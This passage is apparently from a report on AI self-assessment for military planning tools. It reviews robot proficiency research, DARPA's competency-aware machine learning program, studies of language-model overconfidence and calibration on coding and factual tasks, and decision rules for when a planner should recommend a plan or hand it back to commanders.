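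A system can also check its self-assessment. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained a second model to correct the self-assessment model's predictions. In a simulated navigation task and a robot-arm task, the corrected predictions separated successes from failures much better when the original predictions had done so poorly.

### Simulating the plan to estimate its chance of success

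Israelsen and colleagues take a different approach, which they call factorized machine self-confidence. It divides a planner's confidence in itself into five factors:

| Factor | What it assesses | A possible remedy if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with intent | Whether the system interpreted the order correctly | Restate the order. |
| Model quality | Whether its model matches the real world | Get new data or use another tool. |
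| Solver quality | Whether its search finds good plans | Give it more time or a faster computer. |
| Expected outcomes | Whether the plan is likely to meet the user's standard | Change the plan or accept less. |
| Past experience | How it has done on similar tasks | Supervise it more closely. |

The remedies are illustrations, but they show the advantage of separate factors over one score. An extra minute could help Major Mahomes improve a weak search, but it would not fix an outdated map. Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed methods for measuring expected outcomes and solver quality. Past experience and alignment with intent are harder to measure.

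The system assesses expected outcomes by simulating its own plan many times and counting the results. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues did this for a small simulated drone that had 60 seconds to visit up to six sites, in calm air or in a wind of about seven meters per second. The software first learned how the drone flies from 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random controls. It then used what it had learned to plan missions, and combined this with further simulated flights to predict their results. Draper, a company whose researchers took part in the work, describes another simulated mission in which a drone had to collect data from a radio tower without being detected by an adversary.

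The supervisor sorts the possible results into ranked classes and chooses the lowest acceptable one. Each acceptable class gets a weight of 1 if it is the minimum, 2 if it is one class better, and so on. Each unacceptable class gets a weight equal to the number of classes by which it falls short. *U* is the sum of the probabilities of the acceptable classes multiplied by their weights, and *L* is the same sum for the unacceptable ones. The score is then

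(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*),

which ranges from −1 to 1. In this made-up example, the supervisor wants the drone to visit at least four sites.

| Sites visited | Weight | Probability in calm air | Probability in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, in *U* | 40% | 10% |
| 4–5 | 1, in *U* | 50% | 20% |
| 2–3 | 1, in *L* | 10% | 40% |
| 0–1 | 2, in *L* | 0% | 30% |
| **Score** | | **0.86** | **−0.43** |

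In calm air, *U* is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.3 and *L* is 0.1, so the score is 1.2 / 1.4. The software converts the score into a phrase for the supervisor, such as "very good confidence". In the experiments, the scores reflected changes in the drone's ability to achieve its mission.

The score depends partly on how badly the drone does in its worse flights, so it is not a probability of success. Suppose a drone visits four or five sites in 80 percent of its flights. Its score is 0.6 if it visits two or three sites in the other flights, but 0.33 if it visits none or one. A commander may want to know how badly a plan could fail, but should also see the 80 percent.

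Errors in the simulation also carry over into the confidence score. If the simulation leaves out sudden gusts, a commander could see a high score for a plan that is about to fail.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes software that saves simulated predictions for each moment of a mission and compares them with sensor readings. The software measures how surprising each observation is by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a lower total means a bigger surprise.

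Suppose a planner expects a convoy to finish a stretch of road in 20 minutes with a probability of 20 percent, 30 minutes with 50 percent, 40 minutes with 25 percent and 50 minutes with 5 percent. The software adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred. If the convoy takes 40 minutes, the total is 25 percent, because 20 and 50 minutes were both less likely. If it takes 20 minutes, the total is 5 percent, and if it takes 50, the total is zero. With a threshold of 10 percent, the software would run new simulations and report a new confidence level if the convoy took either 20 or 50 minutes. It should react to early arrival too, because the convoy may now be able to do more than the plan assumed.

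Repeating the simulations only after a surprise saves computing time. The designers have to set the threshold for surprise carefully, since a system that isn't sensitive enough misses changes and one that is too sensitive recalculates constantly.

### Tests with human users

A correct self-assessment helps only if people understand it and act on it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid, and could switch at any time between steering it and letting it drive itself. Debris could push the robot off course while it was driving itself, and entering a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could see only the area around the robot and the places it had already explored.

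For some tasks, participants first saw a report such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software based these reports on 100 simulated runs of each task. Some participants received random reports instead, and everyone also did tasks without a report.

Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no reports. They also gave up on more tasks, which probably explains part of the improvement. Participants lost five points for a failure and three for an aborted task, so for those who let the robot drive, giving up was the better choice whenever the chance of failure was above 60 percent. The comparison with no reports left out the people who received random reports, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy.

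Trust ratings rose only slightly with the reports, and the increase could be due to chance. The robot's driving affected trust much more. The reports seem to have changed what people did more than how they felt about the robot, which fits the distinction between trust and reliance.

A follow-up, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), found better performance, more appropriate choices between manual and automatic control, and increased trust. In an earlier experiment that Conlon, Acharya and colleagues summarize, reports of this kind helped supervisors decide which delivery tasks to assign to simulated vehicles and which to refuse.

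A small group of researchers who developed the method ran these studies, and the tasks were simple. Giving up an urgent mission may be harder for an officer than giving up a task is for an online participant who loses three points. The results are still encouraging because the reports were only one sentence long, whereas the assistant in the CAE and Dstl experiment drew people's eyes away from the operation. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* proposes measuring separately how good a robot's self-assessment is, how the robot communicates it and how well the human understands it. Separate measurements would show whether a bad decision came from a wrong estimate or from a misleading sentence.

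### Learning from approvals and overrides

A system can also learn from the people who supervise it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced a planner that predicts when a human will intervene and accounts for the burden of human help in its plans. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with four levels of autonomy: a person does the task, approves each action in advance, watches and can take over, or leaves the system alone.

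The designers first set which levels of autonomy the system may use for each action. The system then records every human approval, disapproval and override, and estimates how likely each response is in each situation. It chooses the permitted level with the lowest expected loss, which includes the human's time.

A supervisor's responses sometimes look random. For example, a delivery robot may find that its supervisor approves half of its requests to open a door and refuses the rest. The software then searches its sensor data for a feature that explains the difference. If it adds door size to its model, it may find that the supervisor approves requests to open light doors and refuses requests to open heavy ones. In simulated deliveries, a robot that could add features this way identified the missing ones and completed its work more efficiently than a robot that could not.

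The same method could have helped the software in DASH-2. If officers had accepted infrared weapons on clear days and refused them on cloudy ones, the software could have identified cloud as the missing feature. But this depends on officers noticing the problem. Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the human responds, so it reflects what people allow as well as what the system can do. If hurried officers approved the infrared weapons regardless of cloud, the software would learn that it needed less supervision. A military planning system should therefore learn from the results of its plans as well as from approvals, and commanders should keep control of the highest level of autonomy it may use.

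### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program

DARPA announced its program on this subject in January 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML*, machine learning systems at the time could do well in situations similar to their training, but could not communicate how complete that training was, what might affect their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The program aimed to give such systems a record of their abilities, the conditions in which they had learned them, the strategies they used, and when those strategies applied. This would let operators choose the right machine for a task and decide how much autonomy to give it.

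In September and October 2019, DARPA awarded four contracts totaling $20.9 million to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations, some on military platforms.

BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) announced the first milestone in July 2020, when the company delivered software to DARPA. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the software could detect when a machine learning system encountered an environment it had not been trained for, estimate which conditions affected the system's performance, and predict a competency score. Planer and Sierchio's results, published two years later, came from the same project.

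SRI researchers studied programs trained by reinforcement learning. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio grouped records of a program's behavior to find the conditions that control its competence. *IxDRL* (2023) presents a toolkit that measures seven aspects of behavior, including riskiness, familiarity and confidence. In tests, programs trained on different games each had a distinct profile.

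DARPA now lists the program as complete. The results from BAE Systems and SRI come from simulated driving and games, so they are weak evidence about how such methods would work on a battlefield. Planer and Sierchio planned to extend their approach to swarms of drones. None of these projects dealt with software that writes courses of action for a commander.

More recent proposals apply the idea to agents built on language models. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, the agent consults its self-model before each task to estimate whether the task is within its scope, competence and authority, and whether the necessary tools are ready. It then acts, asks a question, delegates the task or declines it. Afterwards, it compares its predicted chance of success with the result. The design's value for planning will depend heavily on how well language models can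 estimate their own chances of success.

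## How well language models predict their own success

Researchers test how well a language model predicts its own success by asking it how likely it is to succeed at each of many tasks, letting it try them, and comparing its estimates with the results. They assess calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred tasks a 70 percent chance of success, it will succeed at about 70 of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the model will complete than to tasks it will fail.

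### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

In this made-up example, two models try the same ten tasks. Both succeed at tasks 1 to 5 and fail at tasks 6 to 10.

| | Estimate for each of tasks 1–5 | Estimate for each of tasks 6–10 | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 50% |

Model A's estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose between tasks. Anyone who noticed the pattern in Model B's estimates could use them to identify every failure, even though they are far too optimistic.

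The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Model B rated the success higher in all 25, so its AUROC is 1. Model A tied on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that rated the success higher in 16 pairs and lower in the other nine would have an AUROC of 16/25, or 0.64.

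Suppose only one of Major Mahomes's two options, Alpha and Bravo, would work. Software with an AUROC of 0.64 would rank that option higher only about 64 percent of the time, even if its percentages looked precise.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past results, an ordinary program could learn to display Model B's 95 percent as "will succeed" and its 90 percent as "will fail". No formula could correct Model A's estimates this way, because they contain no information about which tasks will fail.

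### Estimates before and during coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. All the tasks involved programming, where automatic tests can check whether a solution works.

The researchers began with 1,140 short programming tasks in Python. Before trying each task, a model had to estimate its chance of solving it, and the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Some newer models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. The researchers switched this off because a model could have used it to solve the task before estimating its chance of success.

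Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable models were generally no less overconfident and no better at telling these tasks apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several models from Meta and OpenAI.

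In the next experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine offers of coding work, one after another. It earned an imaginary $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any offer. It could see all its earlier decisions and their results. Half of the tasks were solvable by every model and half by none. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every offer, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The researchers ran 512 series of offers, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

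Some models adjusted to their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Profits grew most for the Claude Sonnet series and GPT-4.5, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell which contracts they could complete improved only slightly. Even at the end, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50 percent, although it could complete only half of the contracts it was offered.

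The models' decisions were roughly rational given these wrong estimates. Each model accepted nearly all contracts above a certain estimated chance of success and declined nearly all below it. The models were also risk-averse and required better than even odds, so a modest fall in a model's estimates could move many contracts below its threshold. This suggests that the decisions were poor because the estimates were too high, and that better estimates alone would have improved the decisions.

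GPT-4.1 failed to adjust even though the prompt told the models to decline work they were unsure about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. The choice of tasks probably also made it easier than usual for models to distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, because it excluded every task that some models could solve and others could not.

The last experiment used 500 larger tasks, one of which failed to run. In each task, each model had to fix a fault in existing software and could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the work went on, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to.

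All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their discrimination improved in the early steps because their estimates rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Discrimination then fell below its starting level as their estimates caught up on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

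The pattern in the Sonnet models would be a serious problem during an operation, because a planner with the same tendency would report growing confidence in a failing plan just when the commander needed to know it was failing.

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their coding results show that the models overestimated themselves, but not whether human programmers would have made better estimates. People also overestimate themselves. In work by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, which Barkan and colleagues cite, language models predicted their own results about as accurately as people did, or better.

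### Asking a model to look for faults

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on 100 harder tasks, each requiring changes to about four files. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before the work started, at three points along the way, and after the work was finished.

As a possible remedy, the researchers also tried telling the reviewing copy to search the finished solution for bugs and other problems before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the solution was correct.

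| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

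All three models were very overconfident. They were weak at telling successes from failures, and tended to do it better before the work than after it, when the reviewer could see the finished solution. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference for any one model, but the difference was in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution anchors the reviewer, much as the AI's plan seems to have anchored the officers in the Army War College game.

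The estimates usually fell during the work instead of rising. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. This differs from what Barkan and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet, perhaps because the models differed and a separate copy did the judging. The drop gave little warning of failure, because estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

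Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, the solution was a short, sensible-looking addition to a program, and it failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of success, but a reviewer told to find faults gave it 25 percent after noticing that another part of the program would discard the new information. This method is much like Klein and Schmitt's PreMortem.

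Reviewers that had searched for bugs still gave at least a 70 percent chance of success to 45 percent of the failed solutions, while ordinary reviewers did so for 72 percent. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Part of the improvement came simply from lowering all the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones, so the search did not help separate the two. A formula fitted to the results calibrated its estimates far better, with an average error of about 1 percentage point compared with 30 for the search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed solutions, which suggests that the search found real faults, but this evidence is weaker because there were so few successes.

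Agreement among several models is also weak evidence that their prediction is right. Before the work started, the three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. If three language models all approved a headquarters' plan, they might all be overestimating its chance of success.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

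Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried training, which changes the model itself, instead of prompting. Before answering a question, their models had to decide whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. A planning system makes a similar decision when it hands a problem back to a person.

The training required labels showing whether the model could solve each question, so the researchers had each model try every question five times. They labeled a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right. For multiple-choice science questions, they required three right answers, because a model can easily get one right by guessing.

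They then compared two training methods. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct label, in some versions with a written reason. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise.

Training can change the ability that a model is supposed to assess. Models trained only to reproduce the labels kept on average 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 percent in science. A model could correctly learn that it was able to solve a question and lose that ability in the same training. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of their performance. The researchers retested every model after training and compared its decisions with its new abilities.

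The decisions were scored from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives equal weight to both labels, so a model cannot score well by always choosing to solve. Before training, the six models scored 0.49 to 0.74 in mathematics and 0.42 to 0.55 in science. After reinforcement learning, they scored 0.75 to 0.89 in mathematics and 0.57 to 0.69 in science.

A model can choose to solve about the right share of questions and still misjudge many individual ones. One of the supervised models chose to solve 82.4 percent of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8 percent, but only 79 percent of its individual decisions were right. Choosing to solve every question would have been right 81.8 percent of the time. The same model with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8 percent of the time.

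The skill partly carried over to new kinds of questions. Two models trained only on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 in mathematics, but training on mathematics led to weaker scores in science, at 0.63 and 0.51. On 722 programming problems that were not part of this training, the smaller model's score rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64, and the larger model's from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. On a new set of mathematics problems, the larger model chose to solve 91 percent of the easiest and 6 percent of the hardest.

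A model might do this just by learning which problems look hard. To check, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model could solve the same programming problems. The trained model's decisions followed its own success rate much more closely than they followed the other model's, so the training had taught it something about its own abilities.

Good decisions about when to delegate also improved the final answers. On its own, the larger of the two models answered 69 percent of a set of mathematics questions correctly. When it could pass questions to a much bigger model, the pair reached 80 percent, compared with 72 percent when it passed on the same number at random. The much bigger model reached 86 percent alone, so delegation made sense mainly as a way to save its computing time, which is scarce in the same way as a commander's attention.

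These are the most encouraging results of the three studies, but they come from small models and exam questions. The labels were also generous, since in mathematics a model counted as able to solve a question even if it succeeded only once in five attempts. A commander is unlikely to want a planner to proceed on those odds, so an army that trained a planner this way would have to set a stricter standard.

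### How often models guess

Studies of factual questions include much newer models. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and lets them decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper describing this test, argues that most tests encourage overconfidence because they reward guessing over declining. The Artificial Analysis test penalizes wrong answers.

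The company also calculates a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* describes as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of all its answers are false.

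That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can also know less. On an earlier version of the test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, which means it answered about 19 percent wrongly and left about 18 percent unanswered. Argon answered 50 percent correctly and had a rate of 15 percent, so it answered 7 or 8 percent wrongly and left the rest unanswered. An officer asking whether a bridge can carry tanks might prefer Argon,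 because a wrong answer could be much worse than none, while one collecting ideas to check later might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

Developers can reduce guessing without making models less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the updated test, however, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50 percent and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often.

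### Knowing a fact and being able to do a task

Kaddour and colleagues contrast knowing the capital of France with being able to fix a bug through a series of edits, commands and tests. A model answers a factual question from what it has already learned. Success at a long task also depends on steps it has not yet taken and on how the tools and files respond. A model could be justifiably confident at every step and still badly misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. If it got each step right 98 percent of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would complete a 50-step task only about 36 percent of the time.

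A model that declines questions it cannot answer may therefore still accept tasks it cannot do. Argon's 4 percent is good evidence that it seldom invents facts, but not that it can tell a sound plan from a flawed one.

The ability to avoid hallucinations may still be related to the ability to predict one's own success. Gemini 3 Pro, the most overconfident model in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, also had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Google greatly reduced that rate in its next generation of models, and the same changes could have improved their self-prediction. None of the three studies of self-prediction included Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so their figures should not be applied to today's models. Greater capability alone is not a good reason to expect better self-prediction, since Barkan and colleagues found no steady trend outside the Claude family.

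### What carries over to military planning

The three studies of self-prediction used tasks with quick, clear results. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, and a model can try the same question five times. But an army carries out a plan only once, and the enemy might respond differently if the plan were repeated. Kaddour and colleagues warn that overconfidence may take a different form in fields where success is ambiguous or subjective.

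Military operations are too rare to reveal even large errors in calibration. Suppose a planner gives each of ten plans an 80 percent chance of success, and six succeed. Its true success rate might be 60 percent, but a perfectly calibrated planner would have six or fewer successes about 12 percent of the time. If 60 out of 100 plans succeeded, the planner would almost certainly be overconfident, but a division may never carry out 100 comparable plans. By the time it did, the enemy, the forces and the language model would probably all have changed.

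The results would also be a biased sample, because commanders mostly carry out plans with a high estimated chance of success and seldom learn whether the plans they rejected would have worked. Without those missing results, nobody can calculate how well the estimates distinguish which of all the proposed plans would work.

The results of a military operation can take months to become clear, and people may still disagree about them. A brigade might take a town on schedule and count the attack as a success, while the campaign's planners count it as a failure because the damage turned the population against them. A good plan can also fail because of bad luck. The formula that fixed GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration needed a clear success or failure for each task, which operations like these do not provide.

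Validity is much easier to study than success because experts can judge a plan without anyone carrying it out, as they could with the thousands of solutions that tools produced in the DASH-2 experiment. To test directly how well a tool predicts validity, researchers would have it state the chance that each plan was valid before the experts saw the plan, then calculate the tool's calibration and AUROC. The share of a tool's plans that are valid is not a substitute for this test. A tool that gave that share as its estimate for every plan would be perfectly calibrated, like Model A, but would not help users find the flawed plans.

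Planning systems in which a language model revises its own drafts are another reason to run such a test. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, in which language models did much worse on planning tasks when they criticized their own solutions. Those models are now old, but the result supports using a separate checker.

Simulated battles could provide the many results that real operations cannot. Developers could have a model draft plans for thousands of missions, run each plan five times in simulation, and reward the model for correctly predicting which ones succeed, as Yang and colleagues did with exam questions. But the model would learn to predict success in the simulator, so its estimates would be only as reliable as the simulation of the enemy.

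## The argument that planners need a model of their own limits

A commander who ignores a planner's estimates of its own success still needs some way to know when its advice is bad. The argument for requiring a self-model has four premises:

1. A planner's reliability varies with conditions.
2. The commander cannot track that variation in the time available.
3. The system has, or can be given, information that tracks it.
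4. Reporting this information improves decisions.

On this argument, the system should hold a self-model and report its contents. DARPA justified its program on competency-aware machines in a similar way, arguing that people need accurate insight into a machine's skills, experience and reliability before they can treat it as a partner instead of a tool.

How accurate the reports must be depends on the cost of a wrong decision.

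### When a planner should recommend a plan

Suppose a plan brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails. Handing the problem back has a value *H*, which is the value of whatever the staff would do without the software. If the plan succeeds with probability *p*, recommending it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The planner should recommend it only if this is more than *H*, which means that

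*p* > (*H* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10, *L* = 30 and *H* = 0, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. A planner that estimates *p* at 0.77 would recommend the plan and calculate an average gain of 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 30 = 0.8. If the true probability is 0.22, the average result is 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 30 = −21.2. This gap is realistic, since the two probabilities are Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate and its actual success rate on finished coding tasks.

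The threshold changes with the stakes. It falls to one third if the loss from a failed supply run is only 5, and rises to 0.9 if the loss from a failed attack beside a town is 90. The commander has to set these values, preferably before the fighting, because software cannot derive them from test results.

A hypothetical planner shows what accurate and false self-models are worth. Its plans succeed 90 percent of the time on clear days and 20 percent of the time on cloudy ones, and half of all days are cloudy. With the original gain of 10 for a success and loss of 30 for a failure, using a plan is worth +6 on average on a clear day and −22 on a cloudy one.

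| What the commander has and does | Clear days | Cloudy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-model, uses no plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No self-model, uses every plan | +6 | −22 | −8 |
| Accurate self-model, follows it | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| False self-model that always reports 90%, follows it | +6 | −22 | −8 |

A careful commander without a self-model would know only the average success rate of 55 percent and would use no plans. For this commander, the false self-model is much worse than none. Even a self-model that never gave a false alarm would have to recognize at least 73 percent of the cloudy days to be worth having to this commander. A commander who would otherwise use every plan would be no worse off with the false self-model, and would benefit from one that recognized even a few cloudy days.

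The argument is therefore strongest for commanders who already rely on the software too much. It is weaker for cautious commanders, because an inflated estimate could persuade them to use a bad plan. Language models' errors are mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks gave a chance of success of 70 percent or higher. Only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks gave a chance below 30 percent.

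### Whether the variation changes the decision

A planner might succeed 97 percent of the time in good conditions and 88 percent in bad ones. If the threshold for using its plans is 75 percent, the commander should use them in both, and a warning about bad conditions would not change that decision. Variation in reliability therefore supports the argument only if reliability falls below the threshold in conditions that actually occur.

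Existing planners seem to vary enough to matter. The DASH-2 software that ignored cloud, for example, could get every infrared weapon wrong on an overcast day. Smaller differences also matter when the stakes are high. The attack beside the town had a threshold of 90 percent, so the fall from 97 to 88 percent would be a reason to hand the problem back.

### Whether testing and fixed limits are enough

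Testers could find the conditions in which a planner fails and print them on a card, with entries such as "no infrared under cloud". In the example above, an officer who followed this card would get the same average of +3 as one whose planner had an accurate self-model. The card is easy to inspect, and it does not depend on the software's assessment of itself.

A card works less well when officers cannot easily see which condition applies, since the sky may be clear over the headquarters but cloudy over the target. If a tool handles 40 targets and each has limits on three inputs, someone has to compare 120 values with their limits, and some of those values change every few minutes. A simple program can make these comparisons almost instantly.

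Testers can therefore write the limits and let the software apply them. This counts as a basic self-model, because the software can look up a limit and withhold a plan on that basis. People who favor fixed limits could accept this arrangement without agreeing that software should estimate its own chance of success.

The harder cases are tasks that nobody has tested. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. An officer could ask a language model for a river crossing, an evacuation and a deception plan within the same hour. The army could restrict the model to tested tasks, which would be safer but would give up much of its flexibility. Otherwise, someone or something has to estimate how well the model will do on untested ones.

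### Blind spots

A system cannot list a limit it has no concept of. If the developers never considered cloud cover, the self-model will have no entry for it, and the tool may report 94 percent for an infrared sensor on an overcast day. Such limits may also be the most dangerous, because nobody will have prepared for them.

A record of results can reveal such a limit without identifying it. Suppose four of the tool's next ten infrared recommendations fail. If the true success rate were still 94 percent, the chance of four or more failures in ten would be only about 1 in 500. The software could stop reporting 94 percent and alert the staff that something has changed. An officer might then look outside for the cause.

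This helps only after several failures, and four failures with a loss of 30 each would total 120. The record may also grow slowly because, as CSET points out, combat data are scarce. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could warn earlier, but only if the cloud affects data that the tool receives.

The objection shows that a self-model will always be incomplete, but an incomplete self-model can still be useful. Most of the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested had some information about their own limits, and developers can supply more. Fang and colleagues tried to improve calibration by adding a summary of a model's past successes and failures to its prompt. The practical danger is that an officer may mistake a list of known limits for a complete one. The display should warn the officer when testers have not covered the current conditions.

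### An opponent who imitates familiar conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, tries to deceive a planner. Suppose a planner's attacks on tank columns succeed 95 percent of the time against real tanks and never against decoys. If 5 percent of the columns in testing were decoys, the overall success rate would be about 90 percent. An enemy who learned this could deploy enough decoys to make up half of the columns. The true success rate would then fall to 47.5 percent, but if the decoys fooled the planner, it would still report about 90 percent.

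More test data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the enemy chooses when to show the familiar pattern. CSET lists deception as one cause of skewed data and holds that no system can eliminate uncertainty about what the enemy will do. It also notes that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable when data are limited, because they draw on a richer understanding of the situation.

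A planner can still report an estimate along with the assumption it depends on. "95 percent if the tanks are real" is less misleading than "90 percent" because it states the assumption, which the commander could then check with a scout or a different kind of sensor. Officers who rely on experience can fall for the same decoys, so the risk of deception is not always a reason to prefer their judgment. But a precise percentage might make them less likely to send a scout.

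The self-model would also be valuable to an enemy, because it lists the conditions in which the planner does badly. An army would have to protect it as carefully as its plans.

### Whether people would defer to the figure

Commanders may accept a confidence figure as uncritically as they accept a plan. CSET warns that language models can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and a high confidence figure could add to this effect.

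Deferring to the figure does no harm if it is accurate. In the weather example, a commander who followed an accurate self-model without thinking would still gain an average of 3. Short reports also helped people in Conlon's experiments with simulated robots, though no lives were at stake.

Designers could also have the software withhold plans below the threshold. This would protect a hurried commander from plans with low estimates, but not from plans whose estimates are inflated. It would also give the software more power, because officers could not reconsider plans they never saw. The commander should therefore be able to see the withheld plans on request, with the reason for each.

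An army could test how serious the problem is by having officers judge the same flawed plans with an accurate percentage, an inflated one or none. If officers approved many more flawed plans when they saw the inflated percentage, the army would need strong evidence for every percentage it displayed.

### Handing back too late

Jamming, missing data and unfamiliar enemy tactics make planning harder for people as well as for software. A system that hands problems back in these conditions may leave a commander with the hardest decision, little time and no plan. Officers who have let the software do most of the planning may also be out of practice.

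The decision rule accounts for this through *H*, which falls as time runs out. With an hour left, the staff might produce a plan worth 4 on average, so the threshold would be (4 + 30)/40 = 0.85. With two minutes left, the only alternative might be to stay in a bad position, worth −15, which would lower the threshold to (−15 + 30)/40 = 0.375.

The planner should therefore hand a plan with a 60 percent chance of success back to the staff in the first case but recommend it in the second. A planner with a fixed threshold of 75 percent would hand it back in both cases. If it had searched for 58 minutes without finding a better plan, the staff would have lost the chance to make their own.

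The best reply to the objection is that the planner should hand problems back to the staff early. A self-model can help because it can predict some failures. If the forecast is two hours old and the limit is three, the tool can warn that its infrared plans will become unreliable in an hour. The staff can then ask for a new forecast or start work on another option. When the planner hands a problem back, it should include whatever remains useful, such as routes it has checked and options it has ruled out. None of this helps with a surprise, so the staff would still need a prepared branch plan and regular practice without the software.

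### Three designs

An army could rely on limits set by testers or on limits reported by the system. It could also have auditors compare the system's reports with a record of outcomes. An audit might work as follows:

1. Before anyone carries out a plan, the software records its estimate, the current conditions and its own version number.
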